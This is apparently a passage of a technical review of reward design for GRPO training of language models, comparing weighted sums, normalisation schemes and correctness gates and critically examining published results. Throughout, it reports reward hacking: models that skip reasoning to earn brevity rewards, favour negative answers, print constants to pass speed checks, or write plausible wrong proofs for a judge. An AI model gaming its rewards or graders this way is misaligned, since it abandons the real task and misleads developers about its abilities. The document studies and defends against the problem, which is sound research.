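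The proof also applies to Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Summing the rewards fails here because a₁ gets the higher total, which is a separate problem from the cancelled weight.

The theorem is rather narrow because it replaces randomly sampled groups with their average effect, and a real language model has far more than three behaviors and applies what it learns from one prompt to others. The takeover can also be too slow to matter. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, it took a million updates from one starting point. A takeover isn't always harmful, since a developer who values the auxiliary reward enough might prefer a₁. But if only correctness has value, the result counts as reward hacking whenever ρ is above 0.

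### How small the weight would have to be

Theorem 1 doesn't apply when the auxiliary reward has a lower weight than the outcome reward. Li and colleagues studied this case numerically, with groups of eight and η = 0, so that no response could earn both rewards. They looked for the largest λ at which training still ends in a₂, the action that aims for correct answers.

| Success rate ρ | Dr.GRPO | GRPO, starting with 85% a₂ | GRPO, starting with 60% a₁ |
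|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

(A value of 1 means that every weight below 1 was safe, and 0 that none was, down to the smallest one tried, 0.001.)

The Dr.GRPO column follows from expected rewards. Action a₁ always earns λ and a₂ earns 1 with probability ρ, so a₂ has the higher expected reward when λ is below ρ. On easy problems GRPO tolerates larger weights than this, because normalisation can also help correct responses. If seven responses are correct and one earns only the auxiliary reward, that one has an advantage of −√7 for any λ below 1.

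On hard problems, groups without a correct answer dominate and the range of safe weights shrinks to nothing. At ρ = 0.2, a weight of 0.001 wasn't low enough even when the model began with a strong preference for a₂. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so a single weight would have to be safe for the hardest problems.

Li and colleagues present these figures as numerical results for particular starting points, not as theorems. Conditions can also be much more favorable. With η = 0.1 and a starting point that gave a₁ only 5%, a weight of about a quarter was low enough even at ρ = 0.3.

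Dr.GRPO seems to avoid this problem because the weight still scales the advantage. In the group of eight wrong answers, it gives the short one an advantage of 0.00875 at λ = 0.01, a hundredth of what a lone correct answer would get. Lowering the weight is therefore more effective, although the safe value still depends on ρ. Li and colleagues tested Dr.GRPO on language models only with equal weights.

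### Short answers, negative answers and fast programs

In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on difficult mathematics problems for 500 steps each. They used a batch size of 256, a limit of 512 tokens per response and no penalty for drifting from the original model.

One auxiliary reward gave 1 for any response under 200 tokens. Another gave 1 for any negative final answer, which imitates a faulty grader because only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. Neither scores the reasoning, so neither is a process reward. Li and colleagues designed them to be easy to earn, whereas a good process score should depend at least partly on the quality of the solution. The results therefore apply to process rewards only by inference, which is most convincing for process scores that a model can raise without solving the problem.

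The table gives pass@4, the estimated chance that at least one of four sampled answers is correct, on 1,498 held-out problems. MO-GRPO normalises the rewards separately before adding them.

| Reward rule | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
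| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Plain sum with Dr.GRPO | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |

When the brevity reward was included in a plain sum, both models learned to skip the reasoning and guess, and their responses shrank to an average of nine tokens, just enough for an answer in the required format. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model answered 1. The version trained on correctness alone worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, slightly over the limit for the brevity reward.

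The 4B model's score of 0.220 is still higher than its untrained score of 0.076. The difference probably reflects the response limit more than any skill at guessing. The untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so it must often have reached the limit before answering.

Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the auxiliary reward, equivalent to λ ≈ 0.11, failed on both models with the brevity reward. With the negative-answer reward, the 4B model scored 0.616, close to the correctness-only result, but the 1.7B model collapsed to 0.040. Li and colleagues also tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and only 2% to 3% of them correct.

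A stronger model may be safer because it leaves fewer groups without a correct answer. Rubric Dropout, which ignores the auxiliary reward in a random half of the groups, produced the same split between the two models, so the difference is probably not just luck. But 500 steps may also have been too few for the 4B model to fail. In a run on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the plain sum and the negative-answer reward, accuracy matched correctness-only training for most of the run and then dropped to 4.4%, compared with 70.8%. The sweep also stopped at 0.1, so the experiments don't show whether a much smaller weight would have protected the 1.7B model.

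For programming, Li and colleagues trained both Qwen models for 500 steps on 3,741 problems, with passing all the unit tests as the outcome reward. They tested two auxiliary rewards, one for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do, and one for running in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. Compared with correctness-only training, the plain sum with the 60-millisecond reward lowered pass@4 from 0.325 to 0.096 on the smaller model and from 0.593 to 0.350 on the larger one. With the 3-millisecond reward, pass@4 fell to 0.000 and 0.108. Some of the programs printed a constant without reading their input. These scores come from only 185 held-out problems, but the drops are large.

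The study seems to have used one run per setting. One additional rule is equivalent to the plain sum once GRPO has normalised the rewards, so its runs serve as a repeat. Their accuracies were within about one percentage point of the originals on both Qwen models. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, also collapsed when the plain sum included the negative-answer reward. Nobody appears to have replicated the study independently, though the paper dates only from October 2026.

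*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tests a score somewhat closer to a process reward, which rewards an agent at every step for correctly predicting what it will observe next. The rewards were bounded, but after normalisation they could still dominate the advantages. The amplified signals were about equally large across a tenfold range of reward scales, and training collapsed at all three scales tested, with final results of 1% or less. An agent can make its surroundings easy to predict by doing very little, so it can earn this score without finishing the task.

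### Requiring both rewards, or setting a target

The minimum rule gives a reward of 1 only when a response earns both rewards. Theorem 1 does not apply to it, because a wrong answer earns nothing, but training with it still collapsed in three of the four mathematics settings and did worse than correctness-only training in the fourth. With the brevity reward, this may be because the rule gives no credit for a correct solution that is too long. The untrained models produced answers that were both correct and short only 0.6% and 0.3% of the time. Guessing raised these rates to 12.5% and 20.5%, so training did increase the combined reward, but it eliminated longer reasoning that would have solved many more problems.

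The Lagrangian method sets a target for the auxiliary reward and changes its weight automatically. Li and colleagues started the weight ν at 0.5 and updated it after every batch:

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \nu + 0.05\,(0.5 - \bar{R}_A)\big)$$

Here R̄_A is the share of responses that earn the auxiliary reward. The weight rises while this share is below half and falls once it is above half. After the models passed this target, the weight reached zero within about twenty steps. The models didn't recover, even though they trained on correctness alone from then on.

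A likely explanation is that a model that only guesses no longer produces the longer solutions that training would need to reinforce. Lowering the weight to zero did work in the video-editing study by Zhao and colleagues, but they began lowering it before performance had collapsed. Removing a harmful reward may therefore help little once the model has stopped attempting the task.

This is also a hard test for constraints, because only about 5% of the correct answers were negative, so a model could meet the target of 50% only by getting many problems wrong. A constraint that keeps accuracy above a minimum would protect the outcome directly, but Li and colleagues don't report trying one. They did try penalising drift from the original model, but a weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse and a strong one stopped the model from learning much. Their preferred remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives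 the auxiliary reward only for correct answers.

### Normalising each reward separately

Another approach is to change the order of operations. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, first normalise each reward within the group and then add the results:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i^{\text{outcome}} - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}} + \frac{r_i^{\text{auxiliary}} - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}$$

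The method computes each reward's mean and standard deviation from that reward alone. The paper claims that all rewards then contribute evenly to learning, that developers no longer need to adjust the reward scales by hand, and that the method mitigates reward hacking.

Their experiments support this when the problem is a difference in scale. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more, so they dominated ordinary GRPO, and 68.7% of its outputs weren't in Chinese at all. With MO-GRPO, that share fell to 5.6%, below the untrained model's 14.7%.

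MO-GRPO gives the rewards equal influence, which is the wrong goal when one matters more. In a group of eight wrong answers, every correctness term is zero, but a lone short answer still gets √7 from the other term. MO-GRPO accordingly collapsed in all four mathematics settings in the table. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can cause problems when priorities differ or some reward models are less reliable, and both conditions may well hold when a verifier is paired with a learned process score. Theorem 1 doesn't cover MO-GRPO. In the numerical version of the three-action model, MO-GRPO sometimes stayed with a₂ if the two rewards were compatible enough and the starting point was favorable.

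*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a different argument for normalising rewards separately. If two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if the totals were 0 and 2, so the model learns no more from satisfying both rewards than from satisfying one. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding rewards before normalising them discards the difference between responses that reach the same total in different ways. For example, at λ = 1, a correct answer with poor reasoning is treated the same as a wrong answer with good reasoning.

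GDPO also normalises the final advantages across the whole training batch. Liu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on tool-calling tasks for 100 steps and averaged five runs per setting, which is unusually careful for this field. GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy on the smaller model, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 40.9% on the larger one, compared with 39.2%. When they removed the standard deviation from GRPO, as Dr.GRPO does, the smaller model reached 29.3% and did not learn the required output format at all.

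GDPO's results with a brevity reward were less reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 500 steps with equal rewards for a correct answer and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME problems fell from 55.4% to 53.1% with GDPO and to 50.2% with GRPO. These drops are much smaller than the collapse Li and colleagues observed, perhaps because 4,000 tokens leave room for real reasoning and the model could already solve many of the problems.

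Separate normalisation has one advantage for weighting, because the developer can apply λ after normalising. The lone short answer among eight wrong ones then gets λ√7, or only 0.026 at λ = 0.01, before any normalisation across the batch. Li and colleagues didn't test this weighted version, but Liu and colleagues varied the weight on length with GDPO. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the length limit on AIME problems, and the rate clearly increased only at 0.25.

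They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. Normalisation probably contributes too. Suppose half of a group of 16 responses are correct, and one of the correct ones is the only response that is too long. It gets an advantage of 1 for correctness and −√15 ≈ −3.87 for length. With a length weight of 0.5, the total is −0.94, so training discourages a correct answer. With a weight of 0.25, the total is just above zero. The weight still matters, but its effect depends on how rare each success or failure is within the group, which changes throughout training. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the related criticism that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

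## Paying the process reward only for correct answers

Normalising each reward separately still gives credit to a lone short answer in a group where every answer is wrong. A correctness gate removes that credit. The verifier checks the final answer first, and the process score counts towards the reward only if that answer is correct. GRPO then compares the rewards within the group as usual.

In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, one of them short, every reward is now 0, and so is every advantage. The model again learns nothing from such a group, even though one reason for adding a process reward was to rank wrong answers.

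### Four formulas

The simplest gate multiplies the two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times R_{\text{process}}$$

*HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses this product to train agents that answer questions about large images by zooming in on one region after another. The process score lies between 0 and 1, so a correct answer that follows a poor search can receive almost no reward.

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, add a floor. Their method trains models on mathematical proofs, and a judge model gives the reasoning a score p from 1 to 5. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

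$$R = 0.6 + 0.4\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{p}{4}\right)$$

The lowest reward for a correct answer is 0.7, not the nominal floor of 0.6, because p is never below 1. Scores of 4 and 5 both earn the full reward of 1.

Trust-Anchored Gating, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose for the collapses in their experiments, also has a floor:

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

R_P is the outcome reward and R_A is the auxiliary reward. A correct answer earns 1/(1 + λ) by itself and 1 if it also earns the auxiliary reward. The main experiments use λ = 1, so a correct answer earns at least 0.5.

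The fourth formula comes from Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, who train models to reason about images. They use no judge during training. Fixed rules compare the result of each step with the results in a reference solution, and the reward is

$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,C + 0.75\,C\,S\,(1 + 0.15\,K)$$

F is 1 if the response has the required format, C is 1 if the final answer is correct, S is the share of the model's steps that match the reference, and K is 1 if the last step agrees with the answer given.

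The table shows the reward each rule gives in four cases. "Good" and "poor" mean the highest and lowest possible process scores. λ is 1 for the plain sum and for Trust-Anchored Gating, and the StructReward column assumes the format is correct.

| Answer, process | Plain sum | HaPRL | H²R | Trust-Anchored Gating | StructReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Right, poor | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
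| Wrong, good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, poor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The plain sum can give the same reward to a right answer with poor reasoning and a wrong answer with good reasoning. The three gates with a floor always give the right answer a higher reward, and the pure product does too unless that answer's process score is exactly 0.

StructReward gives the process term a weight of 0.75 and the correctness term a weight of 0.25. Good steps still can't make up for a wrong answer, because the process term is zero whenever C is zero. The larger process weight only increases the differences in reward among correct answers.

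StructReward's format term is outside the gate, though, so its weight can still cancel out as described in the previous section. If only one of eight wrong answers has the right format, it gets an advantage of √7, even though the format reward is just 0.10. The harm is probably small here, because the models first learn the format from 5,000 worked examples and following it doesn't let them skip working through the problem. A more exploitable reward outside the gate could do more harm.

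### What the floor does for a correct answer with poor reasoning

GRPO's advantages don't change if we add a constant to every reward in a group or multiply every reward by the same positive number. We can therefore put the four gates on one scale, with wrong answers at 0 and correct answers with the best process at 1. Let f be the reward on this scale for a correct answer with the worst process. It is 0 for HaPRL, 0.7 for H²R, 0.5 for Trust-Anchored Gating and (0.35 − 0.10)/(1.2125 − 0.10) ≈ 0.22 for StructReward.

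Suppose a group of eight has one poorly reasoned correct answer, k well-reasoned correct answers, and wrong answers for the rest. The mean reward is (k + f)/8, so the poorly reasoned answer has a positive advantage only if

$$f > \frac{k}{7}$$

With H²R's formula, the group can contain up to four well-reasoned correct answers before training starts to discourage the poorly reasoned one. The limit is three for Trust-Anchored Gating and one for StructReward. If the reward is a pure product and the poorly reasoned answer has a process score of 0, that answer never has a positive advantage.

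A low floor is better if the process score is reliable, because the score is meant to discourage lucky answers. However, if the judge gives a low score to a valid but unusual solution, a low floor trains the model to avoid a method that works. For example, in a group with one correct answer scored 1, another scored 0.1 and six wrong answers, the pure product gives the second correct answer an advantage of −0.11. With H²R's minimum of 0.7, its advantage would be 1.30.

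If the floor is exactly zero, a correct but poorly reasoned answer can get a reward of 0. When it is the only correct answer in its group, the model then learns nothing from it, whereas any positive reward would give it an advantage of √7.

Li and colleagues' experiments happen to test this. When both rewards are 0 or 1, multiplying them gives the same result as their minimum rule, which collapsed on both Qwen models with the brevity reward. Trust-Anchored Gating differs from that rule only in that it gives a reward of 0.5 to a correct answer that is too long. It reached a pass@4 of 0.453 on the 1.7B model and 0.581 on the 4B model.

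The height of the floor seems to matter much less. Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model, which lowers the floor from 0.8 to 0.2. Single-answer accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, and they estimated the measurement noise at about two points. HaPRL has no floor, but its graded scores are probably rarely exactly 0, so it should mostly avoid the minimum rule's problem.

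### Theorem 2

Li and colleagues prove that their gate reverses the result of Theorem 1. They use the same three-action model, in which a₁ is an attempt at the auxiliary reward, a₂ is an attempt at a correct answer and a₀ earns nothing. In Theorem 2, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of a₂ to 1 from any starting point, provided that λ is above 0, the compatibility η is below 1 and the success rate ρ is above 0.

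Let c = 1/(1 + λ) be the reward for a correct answer without the auxiliary reward. The gate then pays the two actions as follows:

| Action | Earns 1 | Earns c | Earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | η | 0 | 1 − η |
| a₂ | η | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Both actions have the same chance of earning the full reward. The rest of the time, a₁ always earns 0 while a₂ sometimes earns c. If we compare the actions under the same random draws, a₂ therefore never does worse and sometimes does better. Its expected reward is higher by

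$$(1-\eta)\,\rho\,c$$

A response that earns only the auxiliary reward now gets 0, the lowest reward in any group, so its advantage is never positive. The rest of the proof is the same as for Theorem 1, with a₁ and a₂ swapped.

Every positive λ works because the proof only needs c to be above 0, and 1/(1 + λ) is positive for any positive λ. Inside the gate, λ only determines how much more a correct answer earns by also getting the auxiliary reward, whereas in a weighted sum it determines whether a wrong answer can outrank a correct one. The proof would fail if c were 0, as it is under the minimum rule, because a₂ would then earn the same reward as a₁ rather than a higher one.

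In the earlier example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, where training on the plain sum ended with a₁, the probability of a₂ reached 99% after 395 updates. But with η = 0.95, ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, convergence from one starting point took 1.2 million updates, far more than any real training run uses.

Like Theorem 1, the theorem assumes that the verifier is always right and does not guarantee anything about the auxiliary goal. A model that always gives correct answers but ignores brevity would satisfy it.

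### The price of shorter answers

The gate prevented the collapses but reduced accuracy somewhat. The table compares Trust-Anchored Gating with training on correctness alone, using the brevity reward and 500 training steps.

| | 1.7B, correctness only | 1.7B, gated | 4B, correctness only | 4B, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@4 | 0.481 | 0.453 | 0.634 | 0.581 |
| Single answers correct | 31.0% | 28.2% | 50.3% | 43.8% |
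| Average length (tokens) | 328 | 220 | 310 | 175 |
| Correct and under 200 tokens | 4.3% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 33.2% |

Answers became 33% and 44% shorter on the two models, and pass@4 fell by 2.8 and 5.3 points. Pass@4 understates the loss for someone who runs the larger model once per question, because its single-answer accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

Accuracy falls even though the gate never rewards a wrong answer for being short. After gated training, 38.6% of the smaller model's answers were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. Part of the explanation seems to be that the gate rewarded short solutions to problems the model could solve, and the model apparently became briefer on the others too. It would have failed most of those anyway, but some probably needed the longer reasoning. The three-action model can't show this effect because it has only one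 prompt.

The loss of accuracy varied a good deal between models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a limit of 512 tokens for a short answer, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 66.3%. It fell further on two Llama models with a 128-token limit, from about 77% to 65.7% with 3 billion parameters and 62.7% with 8 billion. The gate also had a smaller advantage over other methods on Llama. The Lagrangian rule, which had reduced the Qwen models to guessing, kept accuracy above 60% on both Llama models.

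When the auxiliary reward didn't discourage careful reasoning, adding it with the gate hardly lowered performance. With the reward for negative answers, pass@4 was 0.494 on the 1.7B model and 0.632 on the 4B model, compared with 0.481 and 0.634 when only correctness was rewarded. In programming, the reward for running in under 60 milliseconds gave 0.355 and 0.595, compared with 0.325 and 0.593, and the programs ran 14% and 11% faster on average.

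These results strongly favor the gate, since the plain sum failed in every Qwen setting. The study's earlier limits still apply, with apparently one run per setting and no replication. Another limit is that brevity, sign and speed can be measured exactly, unlike the quality of a proof.

### Deciding which reward controls the gate

A gate needs one reward that the others depend on. Given a verifier and a learned process score, most developers would choose the verifier. Li and colleagues wanted a rule that doesn't require knowing what each reward means. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, with a batch size of 32 and eight responses per prompt, and then discard the copies. The reward whose copy drifted least from the original model, which they call the anchor, controls the gate.

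They measure drift on text that the trained copy writes. For each token, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the copy to its probability under the original model, then average over all tokens. The average is large when the copy often does something the original almost never did, such as answering everything in nine tokens. Drift was lower for correctness than for brevity in every setting. On the 1.7B model, it was 0.29 for correctness and 3.47 for brevity. The gap was smallest on the 4B model with negative answers, at 0.52 for correctness and 1.46 for brevity.

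The rule's weakness is that a bad reward can also produce little drift if it reinforces something the model already does often. Li and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true goal. A judge that gives high scores to fluent, confident prose might be such a reward, so the method seems a poor substitute for knowing which score to trust.

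### A hard gate, a soft gate and no gate

Of the four methods' papers, only the H²R paper compares gates using a score for reasoning. Tu and colleagues collected 151 exam problems, each with two easier sub-questions that lead up to a final one, usually a proof. They trained on 105 problems and tested on the other 46. They gave the model solutions to the sub-questions as hints during training but not during testing. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, compared each proof with a human-written solution, decided whether it was correct, and scored its reasoning.

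The comparison used Qwen2.5-Math-7B with human-written hints. The hard gate is the formula above. The soft gate gives wrong answers some reward, but the paper doesn't give its formula. The version without a gate is a linear combination of the rewards. A training run involved about 4,200 judged responses, or roughly 40 per problem.

| | Accuracy | Average process score | Wrong answers with a process score of 3 or more |
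|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39.13% | 3.21 | 34.2% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 3.45 | 18.7% |
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 3.89 | 0.0% |

The rules rank in the order one would hope for, but the differences are small. Out of 46 problems, the hard gate leads the soft gate by two and no gate by three. The hard-gate result averages three runs, which scored between 43.48% and 47.83%. Tu and colleagues don't report a range for the other two rules.

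There is another reason to doubt the size of the effect. They sampled only two responses per problem, and in a group of two, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. Changing the floor from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 should therefore make no difference, but accuracy fell from 45.65% to 42.75% and 42.03%, respectively. If the training code used the standard formula, this variation of up to 3.6 points is noise, and the hard gate's lead of 4.35 points over the soft gate is barely larger.

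Groups of two also limit what the comparison can test. The judge's instructions cap the process score of a wrong answer at 3. If the ungated version kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7, so the correct answer would score higher in every pair that had one of each, even without a gate. The two rules would then differ only when both answers were wrong, where the ungated rule reinforces the one with the better score and the hard gate reinforces neither. The experiment is weak evidence that ranking wrong answers with this judge did more harm than good.

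### Where the 0.0% comes from

Tu and colleagues call the last column of the table the reward-hacking rate and conclude that the hard gate eliminates hacking. The 0.0% is hard to square with their other numbers. Suppose that no wrong answer scored 3 or more. Wrong answers would then score at most 2 and correct ones at most 5, so at 45.65% accuracy the average process score could be no higher than

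$$0.4565 \times 5 + 0.5435 \times 2 \approx 3.37$$

The reported average is 3.89. If both figures describe the same responses, some wrong answers must have scored at least 3. With the cap of 3, an average of 3.89 would require about 95% of the wrong answers to score exactly 3.

The most likely explanation is that the rate counts scores after the gate has set them to zero for wrong answers. The result would then be 0.0% for any model, even one that writes only plausible nonsense. It would confirm that the gate gives no process reward for wrong answers, which the formula already guarantees, but would not show anything about how the model reasons.

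The same model's average reward of 0.35 raises a separate problem. It works out to about 0.77 per correct answer, which by the formula means that correct answers have an average process score of at most about 2. Because the scores of wrong answers are capped, the average across all answers could not then be 3.89. At least one of the published averages must be wrong or come from different responses.

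Even a properly measured rate could overstate hacking. A wrong proof with a score of 3 may be an attempt to impress the judge, or it may be a decent proof with one slip, like response C in the pens example. Counting both as hacking assumes that partial credit is never deserved.

H²R's larger gains don't show how much the process reward helps either. Accuracy rose from 30.43% without hints to 45.65% with human-written ones. When Tu and colleagues gave three other models hints from unrelated problems and kept the same gated reward, the models did about as well as with ordinary GRPO and no hints. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the relevant hints.

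### Scoring a search against a human's

HaPRL provides better evidence that a gated process reward can improve on an outcome reward alone. Chen and colleagues recorded how people searched images to answer 1,104 questions, including where they moved the mouse, paused and zoomed. They condensed each recording into a short written trace of the regions inspected and the evidence found. During training, a judge model with 30 billion parameters compares the agent's search with the human trace and gives five marks between 0 and 1, on criteria such as whether the agent found enough evidence and whether each new view added anything. The process score is a weighted average of these marks. The judge runs only on correct answers, because the process score for a wrong answer would be multiplied by zero.

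They trained four models for three epochs, or about 69 updates at 48 prompts per batch. All four first learned to use the zoom tool by imitation. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Model | After imitation | Outcome reward only | HaPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.36% | 33.98% | 44.26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.61% | 44.30% | 50.42% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 37.17% | 42.95% | 45.43% |
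| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 38.88% | 41.46% | 47.80% |

HaPRL beat outcome-only training on every benchmark with every model, 24 comparisons in all. This consistency is more convincing than any single gain, although each model seems to have been trained only once with each reward.

Chen and colleagues also claim that an outcome reward makes searching worse. On the hardest benchmark, outcome-only training of the Qwen 4B model raised accuracy from 6.60% to 8.49%, while the process score of its correct answers fell from 71.5 to 65.6. These percentages fit a test of 106 questions, in which case the process scores would compare seven correct answers with nine. The average process score across all six benchmarks barely changed, from 82.0 to 82.1. Outcome-only training probably didn't improve the search, but there is little sign that it made the search worse.

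The most useful experiments change the human trace and keep the gate. All of them use the Qwen 4B model.

| Process score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge with the correct human trace | 44.26% |
| Judge with 10% of the recorded events disturbed | 41.74% |
| Judge without a trace | 36.41% |
| None (outcome reward only) | 33.98% |
| Judge with a trace from a different question | 28.63% |

Without the human trace, the gated reward is only 2.43 points better than the outcome reward, so most of the benefit comes from information people supplied. A developer who adds a gate and an off-the-shelf judge would probably get a gain closer to 2.43 points.

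The last row shows that a gate gives little protection against a bad process score. The model trained with mismatched traces scored 5.35 points below outcome-only training and 2.73 points below its starting point, even though wrong answers never received a reward. The judge ranked correct answers by how well they matched a search of a different image, and with a pure product that ranking could outweigh correctness. A floor might have limited the damage, but the paper doesn't test one. Its main experiments also don't compare the gate with an ungated sum, so they support combining a gate with human traces but don't show how much the gate contributes.

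Another experiment used the process reward only at the start of training. Chen and colleagues trained one model on 400 prompts with HaPRL and another with the outcome reward, then trained both on 600 more prompts with the outcome reward alone. The second stage added 6.13 points to the first model and 0.91 to the other. This agrees with the video-editing study, where a temporary process reward also worked best. However, five of the six benchmark scores for HaPRL's one-epoch first stage are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for three epochs on 400 prompts, so one of the two tables may contain a mistake.

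### StructReward's results

StructReward provides the least evidence about gating, because its ablations never remove the gate or the process term and no version trains on the outcome reward alone. Li, Sun and Zhao trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 groups of eight responses for each. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4 points over the original models. In the full recipe, the models also learn to imitate worked solutions, judge their own answers and find planted errors. The ablations remove the last two of these. Each result comes from a single checkpoint.

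The matching rule has two weaknesses that the gate can't fix. A correct solution that takes a different route from the reference gets little process credit, as Li, Sun and Zhao acknowledge. The matching score is also averaged over the model's own steps, so leaving out steps can raise it. If the reference ends with the final answer, a one-step response that gives only this answer gets a perfect matching score and the maximum reward of 1.21. A five-step solution with one unmatched step gets 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 1.15 = 1.04.

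### Why not multiply everything?

Once a gate multiplies two rewards, it may seem natural to multiply all the others in as well. HaPRL and Trust-Anchored Gating both stop short of this. They multiply by correctness once and average or add the remaining scores inside the gate. For several auxiliary rewards, Li and colleagues' formula becomes

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

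When scores are multiplied, a single 0 reduces the product to 0, however good the others are. Five scores of 0.8 average 0.8, but their product is only 0.33. If one of the scores comes from an unreliable judge, its mistakes can cancel the reward for a correct and well-reasoned answer. As with the minimum rule, a model that rarely satisfies every criterion at once rarely earns anything.

Averaging, by contrast, can give a high score to an agent that fails an essential requirement. With five equally weighted marks, an agent that never looked at the evidence but got full marks on the other four would still score 0.8. A sensible compromise is to let failure set the score to zero only for requirements that are both essential and reliably checked, and to average the marks for the others.

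Li and colleagues tried the additive version of the gate with three rewards, for correctness, brevity and negative answers. Single-answer accuracy was 25.5% for the 1.7B model and 45.2% for the 4B model, compared with 31.0% and 50.3% when only correctness was rewarded. Adding the three rewards without the gate left both models below 2%. With the gate, the models shortened their answers but did not optimize the reward for negative answers, which correct answers could seldom earn.

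## How a correctness gate shifts learning between easy and hard problems

A correctness gate counts the process score only for correct answers, so the score's influence depends on how many answers in the group are correct. Often none are correct on a hard problem, while all of them may be on an easy one. The size of the effect can be calculated from the formulas for the gate and GRPO's advantage.

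### From all wrong to all correct

A group with no correct answers gives no learning signal. If only one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is √7 for any positive reward, so a process score of 0.6 has the same effect as a score of 1.

The process score starts to matter once two answers are correct. Suppose a share q of the group is correct, and the process scores of those answers have mean m and variance v. Under HaPRL's product rule, the variance of the rewards is then

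$$q\,v + q(1-q)\,m^2$$

The first term comes from differences among the correct answers, and the second from the difference between correct and wrong ones. The process score's share of the variance is therefore

$$\frac{v}{v + (1-q)\,m^2}$$

The table gives this share for a group of eight in which the correct answers' process scores average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column uses a floor of 0.5, as in Trust-Anchored Gating with λ = 1.

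| Correct answers | Product rule | Floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no signal | no signal |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

The jump in the last row is large because GRPO rescales every group with unequal rewards to the same standard deviation. Under the product rule, four correct answers with process scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same advantages. A floor doesn't help because it only shifts and shrinks all the rewards together.

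Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage of HaPRL, because the gated reward can still be higher for better searches when all answers are correct. This is a good argument if the judge's scores reflect differences in search quality, but normalisation also amplifies any noise in those scores.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) supports the worry about noise. In its experiments, removing the division by the standard deviation improved results with a learned reward model but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. A gated group in which every answer is correct resembles the case with the learned reward model. Without the division, the four scores above would give advantages between −0.015 and 0.015, compared with 0.875 for the only correct answer in a group of eight, if its reward is 1.

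*APR* (2026), which penalises redundant text in correct solutions, goes further and uses DAPO's resampling to train only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. This keeps small differences in length from becoming the only training signal, but it also discards the groups that Chen and colleagues wanted to use.

### The shift toward easy problems

GRPO without a gate treats easy and hard problems symmetrically. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for very large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement in the success rate p by

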